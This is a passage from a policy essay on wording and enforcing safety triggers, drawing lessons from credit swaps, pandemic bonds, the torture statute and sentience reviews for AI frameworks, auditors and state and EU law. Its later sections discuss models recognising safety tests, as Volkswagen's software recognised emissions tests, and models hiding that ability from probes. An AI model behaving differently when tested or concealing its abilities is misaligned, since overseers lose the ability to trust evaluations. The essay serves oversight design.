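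A federal court declined to block the deal in January 2018, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CDS Market Integrity After Hovnanian*. That April, the chairman of the US derivatives regulator warned that manufactured defaults might count as market manipulation, as K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018) reports. Hovnanian still withheld the interest on 1 May. Hovnanian Enterprises' *Form 8-K* (2018), its notice to investors that day, said that the company's own agreements prohibited the payment and that the company had a 30-day grace period.

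Hovnanian Enterprises paid after all on 30 May, under a settlement that ended Solus's lawsuit, and told investors that there would be "no failure-to-pay credit event". The arranged default never triggered the swaps because of the settlement, not because of the trigger's wording. In Structured Credit Investor's *Hovnanian highlights 'need for change'*, a lawyer compared the case to that of Codere, a gambling company that did briefly default in 2013 after GSO offered to refinance its debt if it paid interest late.

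The industry association that publishes the standard contracts then added a condition. Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Briefing* (2020) explains that, in contracts that adopt the new wording, a missed payment counts only if it results from, or leads to, a decline in the company's creditworthiness. This would probably exclude a healthy company's deliberate failure to pay its own subsidiary. But Mondaq's *Decision Time for the ISDA 2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Events Protocol* warns that the change may "inject subjectivity and uncertainty". A payment record could settle the question under the old wording, but someone must now judge why the company did not pay and what followed. The drafters made the trigger somewhat less exact to bring it closer to the financial distress it was meant to detect.

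### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The 2014 Ebola crisis in West Africa showed how slowly money reached countries fighting an outbreak. In response, the World Bank set up an emergency fund and, in 2017, insured it for up to $425 million through bonds and swaps sold to investors. If an outbreak met preset conditions, investors would lose some of their money, which would go to the poorest countries. The Bank's aim, quoted in Insurance Journal (2020), was to "help prevent a high-severity infectious disease outbreak from becoming a pandemic".

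The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus. "Eligible countries" here means members of the Bank's two main lending arms.

| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Cases | At least 250 |
| Deaths | At least 250 in eligible countries |
| Time | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
| Confirmation | More than 20 per cent of cases confirmed |
| Spread | More than one country, each with at least 20 deaths |
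| Growth | Cases growing exponentially in eligible countries |

An outbreak had to meet all six, and an independent firm, AIR Worldwide, did the calculations. The 12 weeks ended around 23 March 2020. By 22 March the World Health Organization had counted 292,142 cases and 12,784 deaths across 187 countries and territories, according to Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond*. The bonds still had not paid out on 9 April, because AIR had found that growth in eligible countries was not exponential. Deaths worldwide had passed 100,000 when Gulf Times reported the decision.

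On 17 April AIR reported that the outbreak had met every condition. It had first met the growth condition on 31 March, but the calculation used two weeks of data, so measurement alone added more than two weeks of delay. The Bank divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each, and finished transferring the money by the end of September.

The money came too late to prevent a pandemic, because the virus was already almost everywhere. The Bank's best defence is that the money may have come fairly early for the people it was meant for, since the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the conditions were met, or 0.62 per cent of the world total. But reported cases depend on testing, so the true number was probably much higher. A condition that counts confirmed cases or deaths can be slowest to take effect where health services are weakest.

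The conditions were exact because few investors would buy a bond whose issuer could decide at will to keep their money. But requiring all six together made delay more likely.

The same fund had a smaller cash reserve, which a committee could release on its own judgement. The reserve paid $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, and the money arrived within days of approval. The insurance paid nothing for those outbreaks, although the second killed more than 2,000 people. The committee could act sooner because it did not have to wait for a formula's conditions to be met, but it had far less money to give. The Bank did not renew the insurance after the bonds matured in July 2020.

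### "Severe" pain in the torture statute

US law makes it a crime for officials to commit torture abroad. It defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on someone in their custody. Congress did not define "severe", which sets a threshold on a state that only the victim can feel.

In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows, set a cut-off for torture. Its *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002) concluded that physical pain had to be as intense as the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death", and that mental harm had to last for "months or even years".

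The office based its standard for physical pain partly on health-benefits laws. Those laws define a medical emergency by symptoms, "including severe pain", that would lead a sensible person to expect serious harm without immediate treatment. The office inferred that pain must reach the level associated with such harm to count as severe, and it used that level as the cut-off in another law. The inference is wrong because severe pain can be a sign of organ failure but can also occur when no organ is in danger, as with a bad toothache.

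The office also read the intent requirement narrowly. An interrogator who knew that severe pain would follow but had a different objective would in theory lack the necessary intent. A sincere belief that no severe pain would follow was a defence even if it was unreasonable, though the office conceded that a jury would probably not accept it. These readings made the threshold harder to meet even when the pain was extreme.

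In a separate memorandum of the same date, the office's head, Bybee (2002), applied this reading and told the Central Intelligence Agency that the methods it proposed to use on a detainee, Abu Zubaydah, would not violate the statute. The public could not challenge either document until June 2004, when the press obtained the main memorandum. The government announced the withdrawal of that memorandum the same month.

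The replacement, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004), rejected the comparison with organ failure. It also distinguished severe physical suffering from severe physical pain, which the earlier memorandum had treated as one concept. But in a footnote, the office wrote that it had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe that any of their conclusions would change, so by its own account the corrected definition did not alter what interrogators were allowed to do.

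Someone had to interpret "severe", and the 2004 opinion also treats torture as an extreme practice. The worse fault was that the government interpreted in secret a law that bound its own officials, so nobody with an opposing interest could object. OpenAI also interpreted its own rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, but it published its interpretation, so critics could challenge it.

### Sentience in octopuses and crabs

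Britain's Animal Welfare Act 2006 protects vertebrates. Ministers may extend it to other animals only if satisfied, "on the basis of scientific evidence", that the animals are "capable of experiencing pain or suffering". Scientists disagree about which invertebrates meet this test, and nobody can observe an octopus's pain directly.

The environment department commissioned a review of two groups: cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies and judged the animals by eight criteria:

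1. They have nociceptors, nerve cells that detect damage.
2. They have brain regions that combine information from different sources.
3. Their nociceptors connect to those regions.
4. Painkillers or local anaesthetics change how they respond to injury or threat.
5. They balance a threat against the chance of a reward.
6. They protect themselves from injury and threat in flexible ways.
7. They learn associations, beyond simply getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
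8. They behave as though they value painkillers when injured.

The reviewers stated how confident they were that each kind of animal met each criterion. They called the evidence of sentience "substantial" if they had high or very high confidence on at least three criteria, "strong" if on at least five, and "very strong" if on at least seven. The counts below come from their summary table.

| Animals | Criteria met with high or very high confidence |
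|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 |
| True crabs | 5 |
| Cuttlefish | 4 |
| Squid | 4 |
| Anomuran crabs (such as hermit crabs) | 3 |
| Lobsters and crayfish | 3 |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 |
| Nautiluses | 1 |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 |

The reviewers recommended protecting all ten. A cut-off of five criteria would have covered only two, and a cut-off of three would have covered six. The low counts mostly reflect a lack of research, and the reviewers were never confident that an animal failed a criterion. They also pointed out that existing law protects every vertebrate, although scientists have studied only some species closely.

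This is a reasonable way to handle patchy evidence, but it means the counts did not determine which animals got protection. A government that wanted to exclude shrimps could have cited the same table. The reviewers expected that an animal such as a jellyfish might clearly fail the criteria, but they chose cephalopods and decapods because these already seemed plausible candidates for sentience. Their results therefore can't show how well the method identifies animals that are not sentient.

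The count also gives each criterion equal weight. In the foreword, the psychologist Nicola Clayton writes that simple associative learning might occur without sentience, whereas valuing a painkiller is convincing evidence on its own. She also asks whether some criteria, such as the two that involve painkillers, tend to go together. If those two counted as one, octopuses would drop from seven to six, and no other animal's count would change. Other critics would rather ask whether a nervous system can carry out the functions that sentience requires. In *Animal sentience research*, their reply to commentaries on the decapod findings, Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) report that most commentaries broadly supported their approach.

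The government announced in November 2021 that it would extend protection to both groups, and Parliament included them in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The Act places a light duty on ministers. It created a committee that can report on whether they have properly considered how a policy might harm the welfare of sentient animals, and they must respond to its reports in Parliament. The reviewers had also recommended two changes that the 2022 Act did not make. They wanted cephalopods and decapods added to the 2006 Act, which makes it an offence to cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering, and they wanted a ban on practices such as boiling the animals alive where a more humane method is available.

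Even so, the Act is easy to apply because it names groups of animals rather than the eight criteria. Experts assessed the disputed property once, Parliament decided which animals to include, and anyone can look up whether a lobster is a decapod. The low burden of proof is also easier to defend because the duty is light.

### Comparing the flaws

| Case | What went wrong | What changed afterwards |
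|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | Software recognised the test | Regulators screened for defeat devices, and the company had to test cars in use |
| Hovnanian | The parties could manufacture the event | Contracts could require a link to financial distress |
| Pandemic bonds | The stand-in measures missed the early harm | The World Bank let the insurance lapse |
| Torture statute | The government changed the meaning in secret | It withdrew the reading and published another |

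The first three failures happened despite exact wording, and vague wording made the fourth easier. The sentience review did better partly because it published its criteria and grades, so readers could disagree with a particular judgement without rejecting the whole review.

The comparison with Volkswagen is weak on intent. Its engineers built the deception deliberately and left emails that prosecutors could use, whereas a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone wanting it to. A ban on intentional cheating alone would not cover this. Road testing is also harder to copy for models. A portable instrument can measure a car's exhaust on an ordinary journey, but a model's ordinary work may never include the rare situation in which it would cause serious harm.

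Hovnanian stood to gain from meeting its trigger, but AI developers usually gain from staying below theirs. (OpenAI's former contract with Microsoft was an exception.) A developer is more likely to avoid a trigger deliberately, for example by delaying a release to keep its measured rate of progress under a limit. A rule that considers why a result occurred could still help, though it is often harder to establish why a test score is low than why a payment was missed.

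Late money from a pandemic bond can still buy medical equipment, but late safeguards may be useless once someone has stolen a model or a model has escaped control. The torture statute concerned pain, which everyone has felt to some extent, so readers could see that the organ-failure standard was extreme. Nobody has comparable experience of a machine's introspection, so a self-serving definition of it would be harder to recognise, even if it were published.

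The sentience criteria would transfer to AI least well of the five. Three of them concern anatomy that AI models lack, and a model trained on human writing could imitate some of the behaviour in the others, which an octopus cannot have learned that way. Parliament can also name crabs in a law without soon having to revise it, because a crab's nervous system will be much the same in ten years, whereas a list of AI models could be out of date within months.

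## Who interprets, checks and amends a trigger

The word "severe" in the torture statute was dangerous mainly because the government interpreted it in secret and for its own benefit. An independent court might have applied the same word reasonably well. Legal scholars have found that whether drafters gain by leaving a term vague depends largely on who will interpret it.

### When a vague term is the better choice

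In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow compares rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, with standards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers settle what a rule means before anyone drives, so a rule is expensive to write. A court settles what a standard means after someone has driven, so drivers have to guess and each case costs more to decide. A rule is therefore worth its price only if people apply it often:

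number of uses × extra cost of each use of the standard > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose a precise test for agency costs $2 million more to develop than a vague clause, and each decision under the vague clause costs an extra $100,000 (both figures are invented). The test recovers its extra cost after 20 decisions. If it goes out of date after ten, the vague clause is cheaper. This is a reasonable argument for vagueness in AI, where decisions are few and the technology changes quickly, but it holds only if whoever applies the standard is trying to get the answer right.

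Robert Scott and George Triantis make a similar comparison for contracts in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006). The parties can pay for careful drafting now or litigation later, and most contracts never reach a court. If 2 per cent of contracts lead to a dispute that costs $1 million, the expected cost is $20,000 per contract, so drafting that prevents the dispute is worth at most that much. A judge also knows what happened, and so may choose better indicators than the drafters could have in advance. The parties can still guide the judge by setting the burden of proof or adding examples to a general term.

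Albert Choi and Triantis's *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010) defends some vague terms even where precise ones would be affordable. It concerns company takeovers, which can take months to complete. The contract usually lets the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change", and it seldom defines that term with a number. Choi and Triantis argue that expensive litigation can be useful here because a buyer who faces a long trial has reason to invoke the clause only when the damage is serious. The vague wording also gives the seller no exact figure to manipulate.

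*Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) is the best-known case of such a clause working. Fresenius, a German healthcare group, agreed in 2017 to buy the American drug maker Akorn for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's revenue then fell by a quarter in a year, and Fresenius discovered serious faults in the data Akorn had given to regulators. Fresenius withdrew, and Akorn sued to force the sale. After a five-day trial, a Delaware judge ruled for Fresenius in a 246-page opinion. The judge found that Akorn's decline was lasting and mostly specific to Akorn, and put the cost of the data problems at roughly $900 million, or 21 per cent of the agreed price. The judge called that loss material but warned against treating any percentage as a fixed threshold. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the result.

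The clause worked because the judge had no stake in the sale, could compel both companies to produce documents and witnesses, and could issue a ruling that bound them. Each company also had a strong financial reason to expose weaknesses in the other's case. The arguments for vagueness depend on having someone in this position to decide, and no body that now interprets AI triggers has all of these advantages.

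| Decider | Neutral? | Access to the facts? | Can it bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company officers and board | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside reviewers inside the company | Partly, since the company chooses them | Wide or narrow, depending on the agreement | No |
| A regulator | Yes | Reports, plus what an investigation obtains | Partly, subject to the courts |
| A court | Yes | Yes, once someone brings a case | Yes |

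### Company officers and boards

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", approves decisions about models and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to the policy. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto under the policy. The people who know most about a model therefore interpret a policy they also help rewrite, and they work for a company that profits from releasing the model.

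The policy contains some checks on them. At least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report without redactions, so they can notice if the public version hides something important. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and at least one board member must receive any report about the officer's own conduct. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewer.

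About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could find that a Risk Report was late, but not that Anthropic wrongly decided that a model lacked "moderate capacity" for autonomous operation.

### Reviewers inside the company

Outside reviewers gained much better access in the autumn of 2026. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR had described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements, that did not provide meaningful oversight.

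Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under restrictive terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about their review, but a veto makes the published reviews a biased sample, because readers never learn of the ones that companies block.

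Anthropic has since given up the veto for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, explaining that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six people have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can still require redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it decides whether a passage belongs to one of them, so it interprets the limit on its own power.

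METR's best protection is its right to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. In November METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could not check the conclusion, but they knew roughly what evidence was missing.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or their successors'. The team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with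 OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said outside researchers would get "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge, though it plausibly satisfies a separate agreement that companies signed at the White House. Mowshowitz also praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. The main problem with a fixed scope for a trigger is that evidence of a crossed threshold may turn up outside it. For example, a team that reviews tests may never see what the model does in everyday use inside the company.

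Another weakness is that a company may pay its own evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, which gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with its client. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them.

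Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest protections including public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also grade audits on four levels of assurance, and the best practice at the time of writing reached level 1. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. An outside review can therefore make a developer's claims more credible, but its readers still depend partly on the developer's honesty.

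Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the enthusiasm for auditors is premature because companies rarely make "structured, standardized claims" that anyone could verify. This is a good objection to relying on access alone, since an auditor with full access to Anthropic's systems would still have to decide what "moderate" means. But access can help produce better claims, because a reviewer who sees the raw evidence can point out which parts a trigger could use.

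None of these reviewers can declare a trigger met. In its review of the risks from automated research, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed an "early warning threshold". But under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated research is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. A drafter could change this without giving a reviewer control of the company by adding a clause such as, "If the reviewer finds it plausible that the condition holds, the duty applies until the developer publishes a rebuttal that the reviewer accepts." A developer might reasonably refuse this clause if the duty were to pause, but it would have less reason to refuse if the duty were to do further testing.

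### Three legal regimes

California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice now give outsiders some power over frameworks.

| | Senate Bill 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Write a framework, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
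| Who may amend the framework | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |

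Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are mandatory. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and one that refuses has to show this in another way. The European fine is for breaking the Act itself.

For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California and $300 million in Europe. Delaying a major model by a week could easily cost such a company more than $1 million, so the Californian fine matters mainly because it would bring publicity and because the company could be fined for several violations at once.

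All three regimes let the developer amend its own framework. In California, a developer that makes a material change has up to 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, so the public may learn of a looser trigger after the company has begun to use it. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. A company that picks the convenient reading of an ambiguous clause has a fair chance of qualifying for that exception.

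The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 included a ban on deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was a standard in Kaplow's sense, so a court could have decided what it meant after hearing both sides, much as the Delaware court did with "material". The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The final version relies more on developers' promises, which makes it easier to comply with but leaves a court less to decide.

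Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under the Californian law. A watchdog that believes a company has broken its framework, as The Midas Project did over GPT-5.3-Codex, can complain but cannot sue. In a takeover dispute, by contrast, the buyer has billions of dollars at stake and can sue without anyone's permission. The Californian law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and their reports may be the attorney general's best source of information. No public penalty appears to have been imposed so far under the Californian law or against a signatory of the European code, and the New York law has not yet taken effect.

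### What there is to enforce

A law that makes developers keep their promises is weak if those promises are weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

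| Area | Median | Copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it, so these percentages do not measure safety. They acknowledge that scoring involved judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Several companies, including Anthropic, have since rewritten their frameworks.

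Their observations about wording are more useful to a drafter than the totals. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. An attorney general cannot easily show that a company failed to do something it had only said it might consider. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues also note that what counts as a violation under Senate Bill 53 remains legally unclear.

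Governance had the widest gap between the median and the best existing practice. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. Companies could close much of this gap without any progress in measuring AI properties, for example by appointing auditors and meeting deadlines.

### A late report on Mythos

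A dispute over Claude Mythos Preview shows how far outsiders can check whether a deadline was met. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to publish a discussion of a model's risks when it publicly deployed the model, if the model was significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report. It also required a discussion within 30 days of Anthropic "determining" that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

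*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* compares these rules with the dates. Anthropic began using the model internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 took effect. It announced the model and published the discussion on 7 April, 42 days later. By then, partners such as Amazon and Microsoft had been using the model for several weeks.

The post concludes that Anthropic probably broke the rule on public deployment, because giving a model to other companies should count as public. Anthropic had cited that rule in its system card to explain why it published the discussion. A commenter replied that "public deployment" more naturally means that ordinary people can use the model, which they couldn't in this case, and that the system card passage may have been carelessly drafted. The reply is plausible, since nobody had defined the phrase. Another commenter objected that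 Anthropic should not keep relying on the weaker reading of its ambiguous promises.

The post finds the evidence on the 30-day rule unclear. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes a determination, but the policy set no deadline for making one. A company could therefore use a model internally for months and still comply with the rule. According to a passage quoted in the post, Anthropic conceded that when it first deployed the model internally, it "was not aware of the level of risk that the model posed".

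If the period had started with the first internal use, the deadline would have been 26 March and the discussion would have been 12 days late, with no interpretation needed. Even with the flawed wording, outsiders could use published dates alone to narrow the dispute to the meaning of two phrases. They could not have done this for a claim that the model had "moderate capacity for subterfuge".

Anthropic has since revised the passage. Version 3.4 makes clear that "significantly" describes the difference in risk between the new model and earlier ones, a point the post had called ambiguous. But it still does not define public deployment, and the 30 days still run from a determination that has no deadline.

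A company can meet a dated duty by publishing a poor analysis on time, and a strict deadline may encourage it to do so. Procedural duties are best for getting companies to produce evidence while it can still affect a decision, and someone outside the company must then judge its quality.

### Rules for changing the rules

A promise is weak if the developer who made it can rewrite the trigger at any moment. But tests saturate and definitions turn out to be wrong, so a trigger that nobody can change may soon be useless. Drafters can combine several rules to allow corrections while making it harder for the developer to change a trigger just because it is inconvenient.

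| Amendment rule | What it guards against | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public change log | Silent changes | Readers may learn of a change too late to object |
| Notice before loosening | Changes that nobody outside could discuss | A bad trigger stays in force for longer |
| No loosening while a decision is pending | Fitting the rule to a known result | Some decision is nearly always pending |
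| Expiry unless renewed | Outdated tests | If the duty itself expires, neglect frees the developer |
| Default action if no valid test exists | Escape through a broken test | The default may last for years |

Anthropic keeps a change log, but its policy lets the company publish a new version on the day that version takes effect. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that without a log, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate correction from a retreat. Unlike a log, a notice period gives people a chance to oppose a change before it takes effect. Sixty days would be long enough for a regulator or reviewer to respond. Stricter wording could take effect immediately, because delaying it would protect nobody.

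This requires a way to recognise loosening, because companies tend to describe their changes as clarifications. In its log, Anthropic described the April 2026 revision as "mostly clarificatory", but with "some substantive changes". A drafter could use a mechanical test, under which an amendment loosens a trigger if at least one set of results would have required action under the old text but would not under the new one. On at least one reading of the earlier wording, Anthropic's July revision loosened the research threshold, because a company whose progress stayed steady only because of AI could have met the old threshold but could not meet the new one.

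If a company releases a model every month, a ban on loosening a trigger while a decision is pending could prevent the company from ever loosening it. The drafter can avoid this by keeping the old wording for any model the company has begun to assess and applying the new wording to later models. Courts use a similar principle when they judge conduct by the law in force at the time.

Expiry needs the most care because its effect depends on what expires. A developer benefits from doing nothing if the duty lapses after a year, but has to show that the test still works if the approval of the test lapses instead. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for audits, in which each finding would state its assumptions and automatically become invalid when they no longer hold. A default action then applies while no test is approved. If Anthropic's policy had contained such a default, the saturation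 of its research tests would have triggered a stated duty instead of a survey of 16 employees.

The default should be burdensome enough that the developer wants a valid test, but light enough that the developer can keep complying if nobody can build one. The decision rule for uncertain evidence leads to the same conclusion.

### A sample clause on evaluation awareness

The wording below is illustrative, and no developer has adopted it. It builds on the earlier suggestion that a developer should lose the right to rely on test results alone once its model can recognise tests. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect discrimination.

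| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Property | "Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell safety tests from ordinary use." |
| Indicator | "Before each release, the reviewer shows the model 500 test transcripts and 500 transcripts of ordinary use, matched for subject, length and format. The model rates how test-like each one is. A probe of its internal activity, trained on other transcripts, rates them too." |
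| Cut-off | "An AUROC of 0.8 for either set of ratings." |
| Burden of proof | "The condition holds unless the 95 per cent confidence intervals for both results lie entirely below the cut-off." |
| Decider | "A reviewer whom the regulator appoints, and whom developers pay through a common fund, publishes a decision within 30 days of the developer's request. If the developer withholds access, the condition holds." |
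| Required action | "The developer may not cite low scores or good conduct in tests as sufficient evidence that the model is below any threshold. Before release, it must publish additional evidence from real use or from experiments on the model's internal state." |
| Amendment rule | "Stricter wording applies at once. Looser wording applies after 60 days' public notice, and only to models whose assessment starts later. Approval of the test lapses after 12 months unless the reviewer renews it. Without an approved test, the condition holds." |

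The burden of proof makes the real cut-off stricter than 0.8. By a standard approximation, a result from 500 transcripts of each kind has a margin of error of about 0.03, so a model would have to score below roughly 0.77 to avoid the duty. With 50 of each kind, it would have to score below about 0.70. A developer trying to show that its model lacks the ability would therefore have a reason to supply more data.

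If a large developer put this clause in its framework, Senate Bill 53 would require the developer to follow it. The attorney general could check whether the reviewer had published a decision and whether the developer had published the extra evidence before release, without having to determine a model's knowledge. The regulator would have to agree to appoint the reviewer, and neither California nor New York yet has a common fund to pay one. Money and legislation could fill these institutional gaps.

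The indicator is the weakest part. The public has not used a new model before its release, so the reviewer would have to use transcripts from an older model, which the new one might rate differently from its own. A model could also hide its ability when rating transcripts, and the probe might miss this. Matching is hardest for the most important tests. A reviewer can find a real counterpart for a routine coding task, but probably not for a staged opportunity to copy the model's weights to an outside server, so a low score on ordinary transcripts would be poor evidence that the model could not recognise that test.
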